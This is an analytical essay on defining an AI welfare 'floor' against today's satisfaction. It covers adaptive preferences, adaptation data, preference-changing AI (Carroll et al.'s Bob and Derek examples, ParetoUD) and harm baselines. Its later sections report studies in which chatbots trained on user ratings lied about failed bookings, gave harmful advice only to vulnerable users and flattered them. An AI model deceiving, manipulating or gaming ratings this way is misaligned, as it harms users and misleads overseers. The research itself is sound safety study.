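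Satisfaction can also be compared with today's level only after the AI has acted. To choose an action, the AI has to predict how satisfied people will be, and their own forecasts are a poor guide. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2015) compares how satisfied people expected to be in five years with what they later reported, among people who had been through widowhood, marriage, unemployment or disability. The forecasts were systematically wrong, partly because people didn't foresee how much they would adapt.

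### Wants that reach beyond experience

Preference fulfilment deals better with the deceived artist. He wants his children to love him, and they don't, so his preference is unfulfilled however happy he feels. *AI Wellbeing (2025)* describes the corresponding theory of welfare, that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and quotes two philosophers who call it the dominant view in their field and in economics. Most people want to live in the real world, so the experience machine would put them below their floors, though not the minority who would like to plug in.

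But wants can concern things that a person never hears about, such as the health of Chi's estranged brother. If an AI made his illness worse, Chi would fall below her floor, but no survey or brain scan would reveal it, and she wouldn't know to complain. The AI has to know both what each person wants and the state of everything they care about. If it makes a mistake, the person harmed may be unable to correct it.

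People also want things because of false beliefs. Ben prefers the water from his village well because he thinks it is clean, but it contains arsenic. Closing the well and piping in safe water frustrates that preference, though it serves his wish to stay healthy. If an AI follows what Ben says he wants, he keeps drinking contaminated water, but if it closes the well, it has started to decide which of his wants count.

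### The fox and the grapes

Better information would fix Ben's problem, but some wants are suspect even when the person has the facts right. Political theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are too sour to eat. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, yet if welfare means getting what one wants, keeping them from him does him no harm. Elster asks why people's wants should determine what society does if the available options have already shaped those wants.

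The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply this argument to poverty. Sen holds that people who live with lasting deprivation often come to terms with it, taking pleasure in small mercies and wanting only what seems within reach. Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water but showed no sense of grievance until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that writers on welfare often cite such cases as a reason not to measure welfare by happiness.

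Philosophers disagree about what makes these preferences suspect. Elster objects to how they arise. In the fox's case, a blind causal process works "behind his back" to bring his desires into line with what he can get, whereas a Buddhist deliberately learns to want less. Others object that such preferences undermine a person's autonomy. Serene Khader looks mainly at their content. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) concerns preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones.

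Elster's and Khader's definitions apply to different people. A woman who has thought carefully about her family's needs may choose to go hungry so that her sons can eat. Her choice is deliberate, so it isn't a case of sour grapes, but it conflicts with her basic flourishing. A violinist who fails an audition and promptly decides that orchestras are dull shows sour grapes, though his flourishing is hardly at stake. To apply Elster's definition, an AI has to work out how a person's preference formed, while Khader's requires an account of what human beings need to flourish.

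### What adaptation does to a floor

A simple model shows how adaptation affects the criterion. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 5 plus their living conditions minus what they expect of life. Dara has always been poor and expects little, while Eli is well off and expects a lot.

| | Conditions | Expectations | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dara today | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Dara with schooling and clean water | 5 | 7 | 3 |
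| Eli today | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Eli just after a serious loss | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Eli several years later | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Dara and Eli have the same floor, although Dara has far less. The AI can meet hers by leaving her as she is. Eli's loss puts him below his floor at first, but he returns to 5 once his expectations have fallen to match his conditions, so an AI that checks only the final state finds no violation.

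Schooling and clean water improve Dara's life, but she also learns from them what she has been missing, and her satisfaction drops to 3. The floor therefore forbids them. Nussbaum reports that the women in Andhra Pradesh became much more discontented after the government programme and began to demand clean water and electricity. If satisfaction is measured by what people feel or report, the programme might well have failed the criterion.

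If people adapted completely and immediately, the floor would rule out nothing at all. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* attributes a similar objection to Elster. In the limit, whatever anyone does will satisfy people whose preferences are infinitely adaptive, so the instruction to satisfy preferences gives no guidance. (An AI could also bring about such changes deliberately, a danger that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) connects with Elster's work.)

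### How far people adapt

Real adaptation is slower and usually incomplete, but researchers disagree about how far it goes. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) studied people in a British household survey who became too disabled to work. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 every year. Among 61 people with at least five consecutive years of answers, average satisfaction was about 4.8 in the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later.

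To estimate adaptation in the whole sample, they compared the effect of a new disability with that of one that had lasted three years. They used both a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with themselves in other years, and a random-effects model, which also uses differences between people.

| Method | Disability | Effect when new | Effect after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | Moderate | −0.41 | −0.20 |
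| Fixed effects | Severe | −0.60 | −0.41 |
| Random effects | Moderate | −0.63 | −0.77 |
| Random effects | Severe | −0.96 | −1.06 |

In the fixed-effects model, people recovered about half of the life satisfaction they had lost after a moderate disability and about a third after a severe one. In the random-effects model, they recovered none. The psychologist Richard Lucas, using the same British and German surveys, also found little adaptation. His larger sample followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee suspect the results differ because Lucas's statistical method was closer to random effects, but they couldn't fully resolve the disagreement.

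The fixed-effects figures match a satisfaction floor more closely because both compare each person with their own past. People who became disabled were less satisfied than average even beforehand, so comparing different people can wrongly attribute that earlier gap to the disability. But the fixed-effects estimates are unstable. When Oswald and Powdthavee kept only people who stayed in the survey throughout, estimated adaptation to severe disability doubled to more than 60%, and they could no longer rule out complete adaptation to moderate disability.

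Rescaling could account for some of the recovery, if people start to rate their lives by what they expect of a disabled life. Prati and Senik cite studies that found substantial rescaling after spinal cord injuries. Oswald and Powdthavee reply that scores on a separate questionnaire about psychological distress also recovered. They also point out that a small 1978 study found people with paraplegia significantly less happy than the comparison group, though it is often cited as proof that they end up as happy as anyone else.

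Other events follow different patterns. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used German data to test whether people return to their earlier level of satisfaction. Oswald and Powdthavee summarise the results as showing that people adapted to divorce but apparently not to unemployment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* reports Lucas's finding that the lift from getting married fades within a couple of years. However, a textbook chapter from Replication Index (2026) argues that the benefits of having a partner last, and that psychologists long underestimated how much circumstances matter.

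Life events also come in clusters, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. *Life Events and Life Satisfaction* (Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues, 2025) compares models that treat events separately with models that combine them, using 41,402 events among 40,121 Germans. Harrison reads the results as showing that the estimated effects are much the same either way.

A strict floor still rules out a harm to which someone has partly adapted, because a person 0.2 points below their baseline is still below it. But adaptation reduces the compensation needed to make up for it. Oswald and Powdthavee point out that if courts awarded damages for lost satisfaction, adaptation would reduce the awards. Similarly, an AI that moderately disables someone would have to raise their satisfaction by 0.41 points at first to offset the harm, but by only 0.20 three years later, although the person is no less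 disabled.

Requiring the floor to hold at every moment, not just at the end, would catch the initial drop but not a loss so gradual that expectations fall with it. If Eli's conditions fell from 8 to 5 over thirty years and his expectations fell at the same rate, his satisfaction would stay at 5 throughout.

### In defence of adapted preferences

If an AI discounted every preference that people formed because their options were limited, it would have very little left to count, since everyone's wants depend partly on what they can have. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner who is too slow for the Olympics and comes to love coaching has adapted, but there is nothing wrong with the result. Bruckner separates good cases from bad ones by whether the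 person endorses the preference on reflection, which in Dara's case only Dara can determine.

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes on disability, objects to how people use the concept of adaptive preferences. Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, and others often explain this away as adaptation. Barnes argues that this explanation assumes what it needs to prove, because people explain contentment away only if they already believe the condition is bad. In her view, the testimony of disabled people is some of the best evidence about whether it is. If she is right, the recovery in the British survey may partly reflect people learning that life with a disability is better than they feared. Barnes can still condemn an AI that disables people, because it interferes with them without justification and because losing an ability is hard on someone who has built a life around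 it.

Another reply comes from Harriet Baber, who argues in an abstract reproduced by PhilArchive that the deprived people Nussbaum describes don't prefer their conditions and would choose other lives if they knew about them and had the option. When a woman stays in a bad marriage because she would otherwise be destitute, her staying doesn't show that she likes the marriage. If Baber is right, the mistake is to infer preferences from contentment or from choices among poor options. A measure based on what people would choose from a wider range of options would count clean water as a gain for Dara.

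All three replies can be criticized as paternalistic, because someone who calls another person's satisfaction adaptive claims to know better than that person how their life is going. People can ignore a philosopher who makes this claim, but an AI that enforces floors for everyone would act on it. The AI could override what people tell it about their own lives while still certifying that none of them is worse off.

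### Repairs to the measure

The mildest repair is to use *informed preferences*, meaning what people would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned well. These still depend on the person's own outlook. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's requirement that anything good for someone must be something they would find at least somewhat compelling, "at least if he were rational and aware". Under this repair, the AI would close Ben's poisoned well, because Ben would want that if he knew about the arsenic.

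The AI now has to judge how a person would choose in circumstances that may never arise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences vary with context. If so, there may be no single answer to what a fully informed Dara would want, and the AI's choice of which facts to present, and in what order, could determine the result.

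Better information also corrects only some adaptive preferences. It would help a fox who really believes the grapes are sour, but it might not help someone who knows what they are missing and has stopped caring. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics (2026)* therefore requires more than information. It contrasts the satisfaction of an induced preference with the flourishing that comes from commitments a person endorses on reflection and can still revise. Gabriel adds that informed people can still want to harm themselves or act unethically, so an AI that follows informed preferences may need further constraints.

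*Objective lists.* A designer can instead list things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, knowledge and friendship, and require that nobody have less of them than today. Nozick's view of the experience machine lends this some support, since he holds that contact with reality matters even for someone who doesn't desire it. Eli's loss would count for as long as it lasted, and Dara's schooling would count as a gain.

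Here the AI, or its designer, has to decide what belongs on the list and how to weigh the items against each other. If no item may fall, the AI can't help a young man move to a city where he will learn more but see less of his friends. If gains in one item can make up for losses in another, someone has to decide how large a gain makes up for a given loss. Railton's requirement also counts against this repair, because a person could score well on every item and still find nothing in their life worth having.

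Sen and Nussbaum prefer to measure capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, whether or not they choose to do it. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting has the option to eat. Nussbaum gives a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, while Sen leaves the selection to public discussion. Gabriel notes that measures of this kind have found some support across cultures. They are also less paternalistic than a list of achievements, because they protect people's options without requiring particular choices.

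A capability floor fixes Eli's case because taking away an option reduces what he can do, however well he adapts. It also allows Dara's schooling, which expands what she can do but makes her less content. But Dara's floor is low because she can do very little today, so an AI that leaves her as she is still complies unless the designer adds an absolute minimum for everyone.

The AI also has to compare sets of options, and most changes add some options while removing others. A new railway, for example, lets villagers work in the city but ends their quiet evenings. The strictest rule, which forbids the loss of any option, would block almost every project. Any looser rule requires someone to judge which options matter and how much, and the villagers themselves will probably disagree about that.

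Since each measure misses something, a cautious designer might require that nobody lose either felt satisfaction or capabilities. That would rule out the experience machine, which takes away nearly everything a person can do, and it would stop an AI from excusing someone's misery by pointing to their options. But it would also block Dara's schooling again, because her felt satisfaction falls from 5 to 3 while her capabilities grow. To allow the schooling, the designer has to decide that her capabilities matter more than her felt satisfaction in this case.

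## How an AI can meet the floor by changing what people want

Dara's expectations were low because she had always been poor, but an AI could lower people's expectations deliberately. If satisfaction is 5 plus living conditions minus expectations, the AI can raise it by a point either by improving someone's conditions by one step or by lowering their expectations by one step. Talking people into wanting less is often easier than giving them more, especially for a system that talks to them every day.

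If satisfaction depends on the preferences people end up with, an AI can meet the floor by changing those preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which pleases her more than reminders to eat well. Alice goes back to fast food and is sincerely satisfied, although her earlier self might be horrified.

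### A model in which preferences change

In reinforcement learning, designers usually model an AI's situation as a series of steps. At each step the AI acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's state. The same action can therefore get different scores depending on whether the person judges it from their initial, current or final state.

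In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal when the AI stops. Each version of Bob scores the AI's actions differently.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is today | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step by what he wants at that step. The first act of influence gets −100, because today's Bob hates it, and each later one gets 100 from the changed Bob. Over n steps, constant influence scores −100 + 100(n − 1), while doing nothing scores 10n. Doing nothing wins over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influence wins over three, by 100 to 30. An AI that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore change what Bob wants. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning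 pursue roughly this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

A floor on Bob's final satisfaction doesn't prevent this, because he starts at 10 and ends at 100. A floor that applied at every step would prevent it, but only because today's Bob dislikes the first exposure so much. If the AI gradually flattered him into the same beliefs and he enjoyed every conversation, he would never fall below 10.

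Comparing 100 with 10 also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale. One attraction of the floor was that it never compares one person with another, but once an AI can change what people want, comparing someone with their past self raises much the same difficulty. Another of the paper's examples shows how such comparisons can mislead. A person first scores inaction by the AI at 5 and influence at 0. After the AI influences them, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction both times. Yet an AI that adds up the scores the person gives at each step will influence them at every step except the last, because 20 is more than 5. From the second step on, it also meets a floor of 5.

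Making the AI more short-sighted helps only with some kinds of influence. An AI that looks one step ahead would not try to change what Bob wants, but it would still serve clickbait, which pleases people at once and disappoints them later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons. But longer horizons bring back the incentive to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person can change from a first version to a second but not back. If the second version's average score can be higher than the best average the first version could get, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough.

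### Judging by today's preferences

The obvious fix is to score all outcomes by people's current preferences. The AI then gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, because he currently rates every conspiracy theory −100, and that score would still apply to any the AI showed him after converting him.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers measure his preferences, and an AI is already feeding him conspiracy theories. His floor is 100. A year later he loses interest and asks the AI to stop. Stopping scores −100 under his recorded preferences, so the AI can't do as he asks without breaching the floor. If the AI is maximising his original preferences, it also has a reason to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", adapting a term others use for freezing a whole society's values. Measuring people's preferences again every year may not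 help, because anyone the AI has kept from changing will give the same answers as before.

Lock-in can also do harm without manipulation. Someone who starts using a therapy chatbot may endorse unhealthy patterns of thought that they would otherwise have come to question. A chatbot that serves their initial preferences will encourage those patterns.

Even an AI that serves people's initial preferences may change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step of that life at −10. By his initial preferences, the AI should still push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. If the floor is judged by his original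 ambition, this counts as an improvement.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be of much use. One compromise is to judge by the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. This leaves room for people to change their minds, but it doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet. A stricter rule forbids the AI to alter the course of anyone's preferences at all. That protects both Derek and Bob, but it also rules out much of what a good teacher or therapist does, and in most of the paper's examples it leaves the AI with nothing to do. Judging by the preferences people have at the end is worse still, because even an AI that plans a single step ahead would convert Bob, who approves once he is converted.

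### Asking every version of the person

One of the eight closely resembles the satisfaction floor. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. In symbols, a policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Here θ is one cognitive state, Θ is the set of all states the person could be in, and π_noop is the inaction policy. EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward under policy π when the person in state θ scores every step, even those at which they would be in another state.

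The formula applies the floor to versions of one person instead of to different people. Each version compares the policy with inaction on their own scale, so nobody has to decide whether one Bob's 100 is worth more than another's 10. Inaction always passes because it is being compared with itself. To stop the AI from choosing inaction when a better policy is available, Carroll and colleagues add a second requirement. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto-optimal, with each version counted as a separate person. They call the combination ParetoUD.

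It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each career would lead Taylor to prefer that career, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

In Bob's case, by contrast, only inaction passes. Today's Bob rejects any policy that shows him even one conspiracy theory, because each one leaves him 110 points worse off than inaction would. Bob the conspiracy theorist hates inaction, but he can't reject it, because it is the standard of comparison. Derek's case has the same result, because the poet he would become rejects any policy that makes him a poet.

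Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that following the rule would probably mean doing nothing in many real situations, and that requiring robustness to every possible preference makes alignment trivial. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, but think that if an AI has no unambiguously good actions available, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. This reply is reasonable for a recommender that converts people to conspiracy theories, but not for an AI tutor whose pupil would, in some possible state of mind, resent having learned anything.

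A policy can also pass while making someone less satisfied. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so his score is −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. His original self would score that result 0, but the anxious Charlie is disappointed and worried, and scores it −5. In the paper's results table, ParetoUD selects this policy because every version of Charlie prefers it to inaction. But his score has fallen by four points, so the policy would fail a floor based on his satisfaction at the time.

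### Who gets a veto

Carroll and colleagues count only "reachable" versions of a person. A version is reachable if the person has some chance of becoming it at some point under at least one policy the AI could follow, even if nobody would choose that policy.

This definition lets in some strange judges. Bob the conspiracy theorist gets a veto because the AI could create him, even if it never does. So does a fanatic whom the AI could produce only through months of manipulation, and he may object to ordinary help that every likely version of Bob would welcome. A more persuasive AI can create more versions of each person, and every added version is another one that a policy has to satisfy. (Such an AI may also have more policies to choose from, which makes the overall effect hard to predict.)

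The definition also leaves out the versions of a person whose judgment people might trust most. A fully informed, impartial and calm Bob isn't reachable, because nobody is ever all of these things. A designer could add him to Θ anyway, but that would only make the rule stricter, because he would have one veto among many and couldn't overrule the fanatic.

The model assumes that the AI already knows what every version of a person wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from a large and varied group of people, assuming that people in the same cognitive state judge alike. To find out how Bob would see things as a conspiracy theorist, a designer would ask existing conspiracy theorists. Choosing between the two Bobs is still difficult even when the designer knows exactly what both of them want.

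### Training a chatbot to please its users

The examples with Bob and Derek show what an ideal optimiser would do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether real language models learn anything similar. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky behaviour and political questions.

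Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four. The chatbot encouraged therapy users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, left out the dangers when people asked whether to try something harmful, and agreed with political views, however extreme.

The booking conversations come closest to the fable of the fox and the grapes, because a user who no longer wants a ticket has no unfulfilled preference. The user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

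Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by assuming that most users would rate bad advice poorly. Only 2% of the simulated users would reward it, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and gave harmful advice only to them. Harm to so few users would barely affect an average over all users. A separate floor for each person is meant to detect such cases, but it fails to do so if it is based on users' ratings, because the 2% are satisfied with the advice.

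Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but steered users away from the trip, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. In the version with 2% vulnerable users, the trained model scored the same as the original.

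When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always defended its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, the result is a concern for any design in which the AI itself estimates whether people meet their floors, because training may distort the estimate in the same direction as the behaviour.

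The users were simulated, and the researchers call their setup for advice about risky behaviour unrealistic. Problematic behaviour also increased when they repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But they didn't show how often a company training on real ratings would get the same result.

### What people reward in practice

Evidence from real people comes mostly from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A 2025 preprint of the study describes a test on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all the posters to be at fault, but the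 models on average told 51% of them that they weren't.

In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic chatbot therefore did better by its users' own ratings, but it may leave a friend who never gets an apology worse off, and the floor applies to that friend too.

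*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ordinary use on a much larger scale. The researchers had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation would lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that their family was spying on them, pronounce a partner "toxic", or write every message the user sent to someone they were dating.

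Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, but that would still be about 76,000 out of a hundred million conversations a day. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in some areas, reaching about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The classifiers made some mistakes, and the researchers saw only single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what the user did next.

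They then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the text showed that harm had happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a judgment that wasn't theirs, often because the user expressed regret. One typical complaint, about a message the chatbot had drafted, was "it wasn't me". Ratings can therefore reveal harm that people come to recognise, but a person with a false belief usually doesn't know that it is false.

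These figures don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers, because only some users rate their conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers, selecting the replies this model scored highest did little to change how common such answers were. This suggests that a training signal like this neither pushes chatbots strongly towards disempowerment nor corrects the problem.

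Newer experiments measure changes in people's preferences directly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice about personal dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed AI answer. The conversations temporarily moved people's values towards personal concerns, although the researchers introduced the chatbot only as a thinking partner. The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots instructed to persuade changed people's moral values in the intended direction, and that people were largely unaware of it.

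Other studies concern how people come to feel about the chatbots themselves. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it, whether or not it was personalised. Some of this may be practice, but it means that rising satisfaction with an AI isn't good evidence that the AI is serving people better. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even if they hadn't chosen the AI the first time. The researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been short-lived.

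*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect from a three-week study with 12 sessions. If the effect is large enough, someone may need the AI just to stay at their floor, because it has made time with the friends who used to keep them there feel like hard work. Switching the AI off would then put them below the floor, even though they once met it without the AI.

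### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

An AI can't avoid influencing people altogether, and few people would want it to. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to teach fairness and self-control and that health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. A designer needs a way to permit this kind of influence and forbid the kind that converts Bob.

The scores alone can't show which ways of changing what people want are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she scores them at −100 and 100, and thinks the AI was right to nudge her. Bob's scores are the same, and the actions have the same effects in both cases. Yet many people would approve of the trainer and not of the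 conspiracy theories. Any rule based only on the scores and how actions change them has to treat both cases alike, so it gets at least one wrong.

The missing information is presumably how the change comes about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgments shift from one survey to the next. An AI should follow the later answers if they reflect more thought, but perhaps not if people have stopped weighing all the information in front of them. A designer who sees only the answers can't tell which has happened.

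Consent is the most familiar test. Diana could agree, while energised, that the trainer may nudge her when she is tired. This distinguishes her case from that of Bob, who would never agree beforehand to become a conspiracy theorist. But Alice also gave her assistant clear instructions in advance and later withdrew them, and consent doesn't settle which request the assistant should honour. Derek would gladly consent to becoming a poet, even after a warning that it would make him unhappy. And people can't consent to influence they don't notice, as seems to have been the case for much of the influence in the experiment on moral values.

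A related proposal uses *meta-preferences*, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting a person score a change from one version of themselves to another, which their current model allows only indirectly. Today's Bob could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, however much he would enjoy it afterwards. The floor would then protect something better than Bob's momentary satisfaction before or after the change. But an AI could change his meta-preferences too, by first persuading him that an open-minded person should welcome any change in his beliefs.

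Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences as limits on what an AI may do while it tries to improve someone's well-being. Their first limit, inner coherence, concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A parent who takes on extra work to support a family they then never see has this kind of conflict. If D_t measures the conflict at step t, the AI must satisfy

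Σ γ^t D_t ≤ ε,

where γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. A second limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back at the end, wouldn't much prefer a different course that was readily available. A third restricts how far the AI may influence someone compared with a baseline policy.

Bob's conversion could satisfy the first two limits. As a committed conspiracy theorist, he may have less inner conflict than before, and he looks back on his conversion with approval. The third limit therefore has to protect him, and whether it does depends on how much change the designers allow. A limit strict enough to protect Bob may also stop Diana's trainer, or prevent a teacher from changing a pupil's mind about mathematics.

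Another approach depends less on what people end up wanting than on whether they could have resisted the change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* focuses on whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in how the systems that shape their choices are run. An AI that did everything Bob asked while gradually making him less able to ask for anything else would fail this test, even if he was satisfied throughout.

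A designer can check some of these conditions without deciding which Bob is right. If the AI lets him switch off the recommendations, shows him opposing views and tells him what it is doing, there is more reason to consider his change of mind his own. But the right to leave protects him only while he would still consider using it. Someone who now finds other people tiresome after months with a flattering chatbot can still close the app, but has fewer reasons to want to.

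## What "today" means as a point of comparison

The plain criterion uses today's world as its baseline, but people age, children grow up and economies grow while an AI works. Much of this would happen without the AI, so a designer has to decide whether such changes affect a person's floor.

### Four baselines

Read literally, "today" is a fixed date, such as the day the AI starts work, and each person's floor is their level of satisfaction on that date. A no-AI baseline instead uses the level each person would have had at the time of comparison if nobody had switched the AI on. A stepwise baseline changes as the AI acts, so each action has to leave people at least as satisfied as they would be if the AI did nothing at that moment. When several parties have to agree on what an AI should do, the baseline can be whatever would happen if their talks failed.

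Frank is 78 and in declining health. Grace is 19 and poor, and has just won a place to train as a translator. An AI could slow Frank's decline, but it would also take over some of the work Grace is training for.

| | Today | In ten years without the AI | In ten years with the AI | Fixed-date floor | No-AI floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 7 | 4 | 5 | fails | passes |
| Grace | 4 | 8 | 6 | passes | fails |

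If "today" is a fixed date, the AI leaves Frank below his floor, even though he would be at 4 without it, and keeps Grace at or above hers, even though she would be two points higher without it. Under the no-AI baseline, the AI meets Frank's floor but not Grace's.

Doing nothing always passes a no-AI floor, but it fails a fixed-date floor as soon as anyone declines for natural reasons, so an AI held to Frank's 7 has to find a way to keep him there. A designer could require the higher of the two levels, 7 for Frank and 8 for Grace, but the AI in the table would fail that test for both people. It would pass if the designer required only the lower level, 4 for each, but so would an AI that did nothing for Frank and kept Grace from improving at all.

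A survey can record how satisfied people are on a fixed date, but nobody can observe how the world would have gone without the AI, so that has to be estimated. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the state of the world when the AI becomes available and projects it forward, using separate probabilities for how things change when nobody deploys the AI. It calls the expected value of that future the "baseline value" and any result below it detrimental.

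Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point because a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, which is not a catastrophe. This "orthogonal value" is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which the world is arranged at random. The further an AI's results fall from the baseline towards that level, the more catastrophic they are. A satisfaction floor has no such scale, since any loss breaches it. Their measure also uses only the designer's preferences, whereas a floor requires a separate forecast for every person.

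### Worse than before, or worse than otherwise

Philosophers who study harm also disagree about whether someone is harmed when they are worse off than before (the temporal account) or when they are worse off than they would otherwise have been (the counterfactual account).

Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, argues against the temporal account with a case much like Frank's. A doctor's treatment slows a patient's disease, but the patient still ends up worse off than before, so the temporal account counts the treatment as a harm. Immerman argues that the account fails because a good baseline holds outside factors constant. Medical researchers do this when they compare treated patients with untreated ones, rather than with the same patients before treatment.

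The counterfactual account is hard to defend when the alternative is itself terrible. In an example Immerman takes from earlier work, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher who has annoyed him. Without his anger-management training, Knight would have dismembered the man. The choking therefore leaves the victim better off than he would otherwise have been, but it plainly harms him. Immerman concludes that the comparison should be with something neutral, and proposes asking how the victim would have fared if Knight had done nothing to him.

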